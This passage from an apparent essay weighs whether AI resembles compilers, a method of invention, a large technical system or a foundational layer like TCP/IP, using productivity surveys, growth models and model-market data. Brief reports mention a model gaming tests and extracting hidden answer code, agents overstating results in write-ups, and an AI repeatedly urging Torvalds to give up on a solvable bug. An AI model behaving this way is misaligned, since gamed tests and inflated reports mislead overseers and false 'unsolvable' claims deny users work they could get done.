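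METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about value as well as speed. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard might have taken a long time to build by hand, so the gain in speed is very large. But without AI the researcher might never have built it, and its value may be small. The same problem arose with the shop's assistant, which answers many questions that the shop would never have paid an employee to answer.

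The median respondent to METR's survey reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted replied, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Participants in the 2025 trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is another reason to treat these self-reports with caution.

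The evidence up to spring 2026 suggests that AI made many programmers more productive, probably by less than a factor of two on average. That is more than most IDEs could have added and less than FORTRAN did. Torvalds's factor of 10 matches what some people achieve on tasks they pick for AI, but nobody has measured a gain that large across a programmer's whole job. Coding models have improved since these studies, so the average gain is probably larger now.

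### When AI writes 90% of the code

In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said its model Claude had written over 90% of the code the company added in September. Figures like this annoy Torvalds, and he is right that they can mislead. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 90 of those lines and the engineer writes 10, Claude's share is 90% but the output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is also 90%, but there is ten times as much code.

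Anthropic also stated in its filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Somebody has to test and maintain the extra code, though. A model can also produce long programs as easily as short ones, and it can write extra tests or dashboards that nobody would have made by hand. If the gap between speed and value in METR's survey also exists at Anthropic, the value of its engineers' work has increased by a factor of much less than 45.

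The change in Linux has been more modest. In May 2026, Torvalds said the last two versions of the kernel had each brought about 20% more commits, or recorded changes, than had been normal for years (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*). At first he suspected that companies were hurrying to get their code into version 7.0. Savio attributes the rise to AI.

If Savio is right, most of AI's influence on Linux does not appear in the official count. Developers are supposed to mark changes made with AI's help, and *AI in Linux* (DeVault, 2026) reports just over 1,200 such marks between September 2025 and July 2026. A version of the kernel normally contains more than 10,000 commits, so a 20% rise over two versions means at least 4,000 extra commits. Either many developers leave out the mark, or AI has found bugs that people then fixed themselves.

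People who use AI to find bugs also make work for others. Torvalds complained that AI users had flooded the kernel's small security list with duplicate reports, and that its members spent all their time forwarding them. Savio cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose seven-person security team stopped paying rewards for bug reports in early 2026 because only about one in twenty was valid. A trial that times only the person using the AI would not measure this extra work.

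### A compiler translates and a model interprets

The rules of a programming language such as C largely determine what a program means. A compiler may rearrange the program's work to make it faster, but the machine instructions it produces must behave as those rules allow. If they don't, the compiler has a bug.

A request to a language model usually has no such fixed meaning. Suppose the shop's manager asks for a page that lets customers return boots within 30 days. The request doesn't specify whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery, or whether the rule applies to boots bought on sale. The model has to choose or reply with a question. A sensible choice may still not be what the manager wanted, and the code can also contain mistakes. Whoever checks the page therefore has to compare it with what the manager intended, which may not be written down.

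The difference was smaller when compilers were new. Ryckman remembers "many translation errors" in FORTRAN, and users who read its output and either marvelled at it or questioned whether it made sense. Compilers became trustworthy partly because their errors were repeatable. Users sent telegrams about faults to Backus's team, which traced each one and sent a correction to every site. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and its developers usually cannot fix an error by correcting one faulty line.

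Programmers can make up for some of this by testing the code, and agents now run many of the tests themselves. A program that passes thorough tests may be reliable even if the AI that wrote it is not. But the quality of the tests is limited by how well somebody understands what the program should do.

Programmers also treat the two kinds of output differently. To change a compiled program, they edit the source code, run the compiler again and throw the old machine code away. When they use a language model, they usually keep the code it wrote but often not the prompt, so the code is what people have to read and repair years later. Torvalds himself says that programmers must understand "the end result" as well as their prompts, because otherwise they could not maintain it. Few programmers need to read the assembly language that a compiler produces. Torvalds still does, but says this is because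 he grew up with it.

Another difference is that a compiler accepts only programs, while a model can do many other kinds of work. Even within Linux, developers use AI to review one another's changes as well as to write code. In an August 2026 message quoted by Willison (2026), Torvalds described a debugging session in which AI did much of the tedious work. He says the AI declared the problem unsolvable several times and suggested writing a report instead, but carried on when he insisted. They found the fault, and he let the AI write the description of the repair. A compiler can reject a program, but it cannot wrongly advise its user to give up or help find a fault that nobody has located.

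Torvalds is talking about programming, where he has great authority. His comparison is little help in judging what AI is in a hospital or a bank, or when it answers the shop's customers.

### If AI is like the compiler, is it foundational?

Someone could accept Torvalds's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, because compilers did much more than speed up existing work. In 1973, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie rewrote most of the Unix operating system in C. It had previously been written in assembly language, which differs between kinds of processor. After the rewrite, people could move Unix to a new kind of computer by making a C compiler for that computer and rewriting the fairly small part of the system that dealt directly with the hardware. Linux, which Torvalds first wrote for a single type of PC processor, later spread to phones and supercomputers in much the same way.

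Before compilers, a program was tied to one kind of machine, and a company that replaced its computer might have to write its programs again. With compilers, a company could keep its programs when it changed machines, and a maker of new hardware could offer its customers programs that already existed. Backus's team expected other manufacturers to copy the idea with different languages, and had "certainly no idea" that nearly identical ones would run on many companies' machines. Yet by 1958, users at 265 sites with a smaller IBM computer, the 650, had asked for a version of FORTRAN.

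Compilers also changed who could program. General Motors' 15 to 20 full-time programmers could not keep up with demand. With compilers, engineers and scientists could learn to write their own programs, which Ryckman considered more important than the specialists' increased productivity.

The foundation in this history is the programming language more than any particular compiler. A company can often replace one C compiler with another, much as the shop could replace Postgres, but it could not easily do without C because so much existing software uses it. Compilers are not foundational by the engineer's test, because a finished program runs without one. They are still much more than incremental tools, since they became the base for new kinds of product.

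So comparing AI to the compiler does little to support the view that it is incremental. The IDE would be a better comparison, and the measured gains up to spring 2026 are not far above what good tools have added before. But some of AI's other effects look more like FORTRAN's. AI lets non-programmers make software, and it leads programmers to attempt work they would otherwise have skipped.

Unlike compilers, AI has not yet changed what programmers build on. The programs it writes are in existing languages such as C and Python, and another programmer or a rival model can take over work on them. That would change if people kept their requests as the lasting version of a program and had a model regenerate the code whenever they needed it, much as they now keep source code and recompile it. For most software, they would first need models that carry out the same request in the same way each time,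 or tests good enough to catch any differences that matter.

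## The case that neither category fits

People who call AI a general-purpose technology and people who call it a programming tool both picture someone using it to do a job. Some economists think AI matters most in research, where it could change how people invent things. Others deny that AI is a single technology and compare it to a system such as the railways. Some people also expect AI to replace the people who now use it, including the researchers who build it.

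### A method of invention

In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) recall that in 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn. Plant breeders had concentrated on self-fertilised corn, which gave them increasingly specialised natural varieties. Then they learned to cross inbred lines in two rounds. A new variety helps only the farmers whose land it suits, but the crossing method let breeders make a variety for each locality and later improve other crops in the same way.

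Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, is also a method of invention. They distinguish such methods from research tools that only make existing work cheaper or better, such as a new laboratory material. A method of invention also changes which problems researchers think they can attempt and how they approach them. Lenses, for example, were useful in spectacles, but they also opened up whole fields of science when used in microscopes and telescopes.

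Bontadini and colleagues sort technologies by both properties:

| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Bessemer converter (for making steel), industrial robots | Steam power, electricity, autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Hybrid corn | Information and communication technology, deep learning |

AI can therefore be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, as Baily and colleagues also think, but the two claims need different evidence. A general-purpose technology affects growth as firms across the economy adopt it, whereas a method of invention can affect growth even if only researchers use it. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without knowing how to breed it, and a hospital that doesn't use AI can still prescribe a drug discovered with it. Slow adoption by ordinary firms would be evidence against AI being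 a general-purpose technology, but only weak evidence about whether it is a method of invention.

### Why cheaper research can raise growth for longer

A machine that cuts the cost of making boots by 10% does so only once. If AI lets a research budget produce more inventions each year, costs fall faster for as long as the extra inventions keep coming.

The difficulty is that new ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model this with an equation which, at the values they take from earlier research, amounts to:

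growth rate of the stock of ideas = q × R / Q³

Here Q is the stock of ideas, R is research spending and q is how productive that spending is. Because of the Q³, doubling the stock makes the next 1% increase eight times as expensive.

Suppose research spending rises by 3% a year, which is just enough to keep the stock of ideas growing at 1%. AI then makes research 50% more productive, once and for all:

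| Years after the improvement | Growth of the stock of ideas | Stock compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50% | The same |
| 10 | 1.33% | 4% larger |
| 20 | 1.22% | 7% larger |
| 50 | 1.08% | 12% larger |
| Eventually | 1.00% | 14% larger |

So a single improvement in research also gives a gain that ends, but the gain takes decades to arrive in full. For growth to stay higher, AI has to go on making research more productive. If it did so by 3% every year, the stock of ideas would end up growing at 2% a year instead of 1%. (This leaves out the extra research that a richer economy could afford, which would make both effects larger.)

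Bontadini and colleagues give another reason to expect a large effect, which is the size of the sector that AI improves. Steam engine production took about a century to reach 4% of British GDP, so for a long time even rapid progress in engines barely affected GDP. Software already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, and adding research, design, marketing and other business know-how brings the share to 10–15%. When this work becomes cheaper, other firms also buy more of it, which raises their productivity.

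### Discoveries, saved hours and untested ideas

The best evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's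 *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, so AI did more than speed up routine work. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a suitable language, as OpenAI did for its main result on the Poincaré conjecture. Few products depend on any of these results, so their effect on growth may be small or very slow.

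In other sciences, the evidence is mostly about time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. A scientist who used to need 50 hours for a week's work would now need about 43, a 16% gain in speed. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

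The survey also asked about untested hypotheses. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Google sells AI, so this finding is more persuasive than the one about saved hours, which makes AI look better.

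AI can help with some of those later stages. Baily and colleagues mention "digital twins", computer models of a material, a machine or a patient that can replace some physical testing. Generative AI can also repair imperfect images, such as a telescope's picture of a distant galaxy, using what it has learned about how such images usually look. Baily and colleagues are less sure that AI saves time on literature reviews and grant applications once the time spent checking the drafts is counted. They also report a dispute over whether generative AI learns the structure behind its data or only a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that could never yield a scientific law. The year's mathematical results weaken the second view for mathematics, but finding a proof is different from finding a law of nature in measurements.

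Counting papers is a more direct way to measure research output, but it has become unreliable. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026. The server's statement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From October, arXiv accepted only two papers a month from each person, but submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A good part of the increase may be papers that were not worth writing before AI reduced the effort required, so the number of papers may overstate how much research has grown.

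### A large technical system

*Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) objects that economists designed the general-purpose category for a single technology that other industries use as a component. AI is a composite of algorithms, computing power and data, each with its own suppliers, prices and regulations. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one supplier improves the quality of one product, and every user benefits. In Vannuccini and Prytkova's account, users press for improvements in different parts. A maker of self-driving cars needs more accurate algorithms, and chips that don't drain the battery. A drug company needs medical records to train on, and algorithms whose results it can explain.

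They propose to treat AI as a "large technical system", a term that historians and sociologists use for networks such as railways, telephones and electricity supply. Four of the ideas that come with the term apply readily to AI:

| Term | Meaning | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| System builder | Somebody who joins the parts together and extends the system | A company that develops models, arranges the computing power and sells access |
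| Reverse salient | A part that has fallen behind and holds back the rest | Medical records that developers cannot obtain, although the algorithms and chips are ready |
| Load factor | Average output divided by maximum output | How busy a data centre is over a whole day |
| Momentum | The resistance to change that a system acquires as it grows | Contracts, buildings and trained staff that all assume the present design |

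This view's most distinctive prediction is that extra demand may achieve little until the reverse salient, the part of the system that lags, has caught up. Under the general-purpose view, by contrast, more demand from users gives the supplier a reason to improve the technology. Training data could become the lagging part. Baily and colleagues explain that developers began with information-rich text, such as Wikipedia and scientific articles, and get less from each addition as they move on to noisier text such as social media posts. If data became the main obstacle, a shop that offered to pay twice as much for a better model would not get one any sooner. Progress would come in bursts, and whoever controlled the scarce part could charge heavily for it.

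The two views also differ on why new technologies take so long to have an effect. With a general-purpose technology, the delay comes mainly from users, who have to reorganise their work. Vannuccini and Prytkova expect AI's delays to come mainly from suppliers, who have to collect data, obtain hardware and hire specialists. Kane and Baily's industry studies support the general-purpose view on this point, since the obstacles they found were mostly on the users' side.

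Part of the 2021 argument is out of date. Vannuccini and Prytkova denied that AI was pervasive, partly because AI jobs made up at most 2.4% of job advertisements in any American sector in 2019. AI skills now appear in a much larger share of advertisements. They also thought that AI mostly replaced older software in firms that were already heavily computerised, and that older ways of working remained close substitutes for it. This describes a shop's recommendation system well, but not a coding agent that does work programmers used to do.

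Vannuccini and Prytkova's description of AI as a large technical system has held up better. The 2024 version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?*, compares AI with infrastructure such as the internet. But AI could be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Electricity supply is a standard example of a large technical system, and electricity is on all eleven lists of general-purpose technologies that Ristuccia and Solomou compared. Vannuccini and Prytkova also call a technology "large" whether one sector uses it heavily or many sectors use it a little, so the term is less informative about economic effects than the criteria it is meant to replace.

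### A substitute for workers, including AI researchers

People have long used tools to make better versions of those tools. Engineers design computer chips on computers and write compilers with the help of compilers. In each case, though, people decide what to try next and judge whether it worked. If an AI model could also do that, it could develop a better model, which could then develop an even better one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) calls this recursive self-improvement and describes it as the goal of the leading AI companies. No earlier technology could have done this, so the electric motor and the compiler are not useful guides to what would happen if AI did.

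Self-improvement would accelerate only if the speed of AI research grew faster than the amount of research each new model requires. Suppose each new model makes research 10% faster. If each model also requires 20% more research than the last, it will take about 9% longer to develop. If it requires only 5% more, it will take less time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most detailed evidence that AI has begun to take over this work. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

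The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale. Because a Claude model was rating Claude's work, leniency could have inflated the 26%, although leniency alone would not easily explain such a steep rise. The index measures who leads the work, not how much faster the research goes as a result.

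*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of a harder skill, inventing something new. Human researchers had recently published a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the researchers' paper to find a technique that worked as well, and let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique, so their results were not a fair test of invention.

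That test covers a single technique, but Kirgis and colleagues found the same weakness in a different test. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how they gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars in computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other failings, the agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, were slow to abandon approaches that didn't work, and responded unimaginatively when a study's design turned out to be flawed.

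These results may not hold for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. One reason is that models can cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way, and once extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured ability therefore depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. A model that cheats also needs close supervision when it does research, because a false result that passes the test is worse than no result.

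Outside AI research, the newest models cannot yet fully replace staff either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Why the slowest task sets the limit

Claude can lead a quarter of a company's research tasks while AI agents fail at whole research projects, because a project needs every one of its steps. Jones and Tonetti call the steps that hold up the rest "weak links". Suppose a laboratory needs one hypothesis and one experiment for every finding. It has ten people, each of whom can produce one hypothesis or run one experiment a day. AI then makes the hypotheses ten times faster to produce:

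| Case | Hypotheses a day | Experiments a day | Findings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| With AI, if nobody changes jobs | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| With AI, after the best reallocation of staff | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| If hypotheses took no time at all | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If nobody changes jobs, the laboratory makes no more findings than before and adds 45 untested hypotheses to its backlog every day, an extreme case of what many scientists told Codreanu and colleagues. Moving people to the experiments raises output by 82%. Even if producing hypotheses took no time, output could only double, because experiments took up half of everyone's time.

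Most tasks are less rigidly tied together than this. Jones and Tonetti measure how far more of one task can make up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when tasks must come in fixed proportions, and below 1 every task remains essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, GDP is multiplied by:

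(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They apply this to all the tasks that software performs today, about 2% of GDP, and to all the work that people do with their minds, which they put at a third:

| Elasticity σ | Gain in GDP from perfect software | Gain in GDP from automating all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.5, but nobody knows the number precisely, and the range shows how much depends on it. If AI lets people work around a weak link, for instance by replacing an experiment with a simulation, the gain is larger than the formula predicts for a low σ.

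The model also fits mathematics, where AI can produce a proof and a computer can check it, leaving few slow human steps. AI research falls in between. Agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still takes computing time, and somebody has to decide whether it was worth running.

Jones and Tonetti also applied the model to American productivity since 1950. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after that year, private business would have had no growth in total factor productivity, even with machines improving as fast as they did. On this account, growth came from automating more tasks. The result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated, which Jones and Tonetti call the weak point of a very preliminary paper. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, halting automation in 1950 would still have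 removed at least 45% of the growth.

They expect future growth to speed up too, but slowly, with output in 2040 only 4% above its earlier trend. The speed-up stays slow for the next 75 years whether or not AI can eventually do everything.

The substitution view differs in when it expects the largest gains. With an ordinary innovation, the last firms to adopt it usually add only small gains. With weak links, automating the last tasks brings the largest gains. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first third of the economy raises output by half, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. A small effect today is therefore poor evidence against the view that AI will replace workers, though it doesn't support that view either.

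The view also implies that wages will eventually make up almost all of national income if a few tasks always need people, because everything machines do will become nearly free. If machines can do every task, all of that income will go to the machines' owners.

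## Whether other products are built on AI models as they are on TCP/IP and Linux

Other products depend on TCP/IP and Linux. AI could transform research, or take over much of people's work, without other products coming to depend on it in the same way. The history of how TCP/IP and Linux gained that role suggests what to look for in AI.

### The arithmetic of a shared layer

Suppose people want e-mail, web pages and phone calls over copper, fibre, radio and satellite. Without a common protocol, somebody has to adapt each of the three applications to each of the four networks, which takes 12 adaptations. With one, each application and each network has to work only with the protocol, which takes 7. In general, M applications on N networks need M × N adaptations without a common protocol and M + N with one. For 100 applications and 20 networks, the totals are 2,000 and 120. With the protocol,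 adding a 21st network takes one adaptation instead of 100.

Computer scientists call this kind of common interface a spanning layer because it hides the variety beneath it from everything above it. They draw the internet as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of network at the bottom, and the Internet Protocol (IP) at the narrow waist.

A second protocol at the waist brings back some of the adaptations that a single protocol avoids. In *Watching the Waist of the Protocol Hourglass*, the network engineer Deering (1998) pointed out that running a new version of IP beside the old one doubles the number of interfaces. If every application and network in the larger example had to support both versions, the 120 adaptations would become 240.

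### Why a weak promise spreads

*On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2016) formalizes the hourglass picture as a theorem that covers both IP and the Unix kernel interface, the set of system calls programs use to get files, memory or a network connection from the operating system. Linux provides much the same calls.

Beck calls an interface weaker than another if it promises less. If S₁ is weaker than S₂, then:

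- applications(S₁) ⊆ applications(S₂)
- implementations(S₁) ⊇ implementations(S₂)

The weaker interface supports at most the same applications as the stronger one, because a program that needs only a few guarantees still works when it gets more. At least as many systems can provide the weaker interface, because a system that can meet many guarantees can also meet a few of them.

IP only attempts to deliver each packet. If it guaranteed delivery within 50 milliseconds, phone calls would be easier to support, but IP could not run over a link through a high-orbit satellite, which takes about a quarter of a second. IP's weak guarantee rules out few applications because TCP adds the missing reliability at the two ends. Beck advises choosing the weakest interface that still supports the applications people consider necessary. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) adds that designers can weaken the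 interface further if they are willing to give up some of those applications, such as ones that always need extremely short delays.

The theorem explains why so many networks can carry IP, but not why so many applications use it, since a weaker interface supports fewer applications. Beck believes, without proof, that so many use it because IP, like Unix, offers simple, independent operations that people can combine in ways the designers never considered. In early operating systems, often only privileged code could start a new process (a running program). Unix reduced this to a call named fork, which copies the current process, and left loading a different program or changing the copy's priority to other calls. Ordinary users could then write their own command interpreters, and developers have since adapted Unix-like systems to phones.

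A good specification also needs working software. Systems Approach's *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas* credits the internet's early growth partly to a running version of TCP/IP with a programming interface that developers could use immediately.

### How a protocol outlives better ones

A narrow waist can also form without anybody designing it. Akhshabi and Dovrolis, in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, built a model called EvoArch in which protocols appear at random in ten layers and connect at random to protocols in the layer below. A protocol's value comes entirely from what uses it:

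value of a protocol = sum of the values of the protocols that use it

Protocols in the top layer have a value of 1. A protocol's competitors are those in its layer that serve at least 60% of its users. In each round, it dies with probability e^(−r/(1−r)), where r is its value divided by that of its strongest competitor. A protocol with half its competitor's value has a 37% chance of dying, and one with nine tenths has about a 0.01% chance. Anything that depended only on the dead protocol also dies.

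Over 1,000 simulation runs, the stack typically narrowed in the middle. Near the bottom, almost every protocol serves almost everything above it, so competing protocols have similar values and few disappear. Near the top, protocols are specialised and hardly compete. In the middle, they overlap enough to compete, and their values differ enough that the less valuable ones disappear. The few that remain there last far longer than other protocols. When Akhshabi and Dovrolis varied the quality of the protocols, the ones that lasted longest were often not the best.

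EvoArch leaves out standards committees, costs and much else, and its creators accept that other models could produce the same shape. But it suggests a useful test. To become a lasting base, an AI model needs valuable products that use it and don't use its rivals, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

### What builders get from Linux and Postgres

Programs rely on Linux because its interface hardly changes. *Transcending POSIX* (Enberg, Rao and colleagues, 2022) dates the Unix calls for opening, reading and writing files to 1969 and those for networking to 1983. Programmers still use all of them. Torvalds insists that a new kernel must not break programs that worked on the old one, so a company can update Linux without rewriting its software.

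Postgres offers SQL, a query language that became a standard in the 1980s, and transactions, which keep a shop's orders consistent with its stock counts. Its developers fix faults in each major version for five years. After that, the shop can keep running the old version, at some risk, because it has its own copy.

Enberg and colleagues argue that even the Unix interface has become outdated, because it assumes that the main processor does the computing. A program that uses a graphics processor, as AI models do, has to go through separate software such as Nvidia's CUDA, and Linux treats the graphics processor as a peripheral device. Many developers also work in languages such as JavaScript and never see the system calls, but those languages still run on Linux and need it as much as before.

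### Language models under the same tests

Most language models also have a simple interface, in which a program sends text and gets text back. Many suppliers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a developer can often try another company's model by changing the web address, API key and model name.

In Beck's terms, returning some text is a very weak promise that many systems can keep. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of available models grew from about 250 to about 650 during 2025.

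But this guarantee is too weak for most applications. The web shop needs its assistant to state the returns policy correctly, and the interface can't ensure that. IP is also unreliable, but TCP detects and repairs IP's failures, whereas the shop's software usually can't detect that a fluent answer is wrong. Programming is a partial exception because agents can test their code, which may be one reason programmers find these models so useful.

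Developers therefore depend on how a particular model behaves, which no specification defines. Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a rival model that costs 4 cents a question. It runs 2,000 saved questions through the new model for $80, finds that 5% of the answers differ in substance, and pays an employee $3 to check each of those 100 answers. The move costs $380, plus the cost of any rewording of the instructions. That is cheap, but a hospital would have to test far more.

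Switching models is more difficult when a product uses a model for many steps in a row. If a new model has a 99% chance of handling each step as the old one did, 18% of 20-step tasks will still differ in at least one step (1 − 0.99²⁰). As products use agents for longer tasks, their developers may find it harder to leave a model they have tested.

Developers sometimes have to switch models because the owner retires the one they use. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of its original Codex models about three days' notice that it would shut off access. It made an exception for researchers after they complained that they could no longer repeat published experiments. Notice periods have since become longer, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days. Even so, a company can keep running an old version of Postgres, but it can't do that with a closed model, which only the owner and the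 owner's partners can run.

Access to AI models is also less open than access to TCP/IP, because a customer needs an account and the supplier can refuse one. Beck describes a similar requirement in the Grid, an earlier framework for sharing computers, storage and networks, which required an official certificate for every user and machine. The Grid's promoters compared it to the internet's narrow waist, but by Beck's theorem a layer without that requirement would have had more possible implementations. Beck leaves open how much the certificates held the Grid back.

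When an AI supplier's service fails, every product that relies on it fails too, unless the developers have arranged a replacement. If each of two suppliers is down 0.5% of the time, an online shop that uses one of them for its AI assistant loses the assistant for about 44 hours a year. If the shop can switch between them automatically and they fail independently, it loses the assistant for only about 13 minutes. The actual figure could be higher, because both suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. But if the shop loses its connection to the internet, it has no alternative network to switch to.

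### Developers try many models and mostly use one

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, provides the most detailed public evidence on switching. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied it from January to April 2025 and found that four popular apps each sent their traffic to several models. The two largest apps, Cline and Roo Code, are programming tools that let users choose the model, so this shows that the apps work with many models but not that each user uses many.

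Customers still preferred some models over others, even though switching was easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude remained more popular in both coding apps. When Claude 3.7 launched, its users came mainly from Claude 3.5, and demand for other companies' models barely changed. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the tests didn't measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with the coding tools.

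Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. However, most of these firms sent over 90% of their traffic to one model, which looks more like experimentation than lasting use of several models. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so the figures are weak evidence about switching between AI companies.

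The most popular models change quickly. The top ten on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February. This overstates the instability, because much of the turnover consisted of upgrades. Linux gets a new version every two or three months, so counting each version as a separate product would show the same churn. Turnover among companies is better evidence of instability. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, whereas no competing protocol has overtaken IP in four decades.

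Over a longer period, Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that market concentration fell by more than half in three years. The sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is like going from about two equal companies to about five. Concentration is higher within individual uses. Demirer and colleagues put programming, health and marketing on OpenRouter between 3,000 and 5,000, the equivalent of two or three equal companies, and translation near 8,000.

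OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Developers who want to switch models easily have a reason to use it, so its customers probably switch more than most.

### How much traffic comes from finished products

If people mainly use models to write software that later runs without them, AI is mostly a build-time tool. In the week before 11 April 2025, the ten biggest apps that Fradkin could observe used these amounts:

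| Apps | Tokens, billions | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cline and Roo Code (programming) | 546 | 79% |
| Shapes Inc, SillyTavern and Chub AI (chat and invented characters) | 92 | 13% |
| DocsLoop (extracting data from documents) | 14 | 2% |
| The other four | 39 | 6% |

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming has since grown from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. Its share of requests is smaller because programming requests, which include long stretches of existing code, are three to four times as long as general ones. If programming accounts for half of the tokens, it accounts for only 20–25% of the requests.

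Companies that sell models see a broader mix. A programming interface, or API, lets software call a model without a person typing into a chat window. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's API in 2025 involved coding, so more than half was something else, such as office work. It also reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. The coding share may have risen since, as The Decoder reports that by February 2026 coding was moving from Anthropic's chat service to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing part of the traffic.

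None of these figures separates run-time from build-time use. A company may use the API once to sort a million old records, which is automated use, but nothing depends on a model afterwards. Programming traffic often passes through a finished product such as Cline, which can't work without a model, although a checkout page written with Cline can. Chat characters and document readers stop working without a model, so products built on AI clearly exist. In the OpenRouter data, they are a much smaller business than helping people program.

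This division could become less useful as agents become more common. Anthropic (2026) describes a shift over the past year from conversations to long-running tasks. If a company has an agent maintain its software every night, the software will still run when the model is unavailable, but the maintenance will stop.

### The database under ChatGPT

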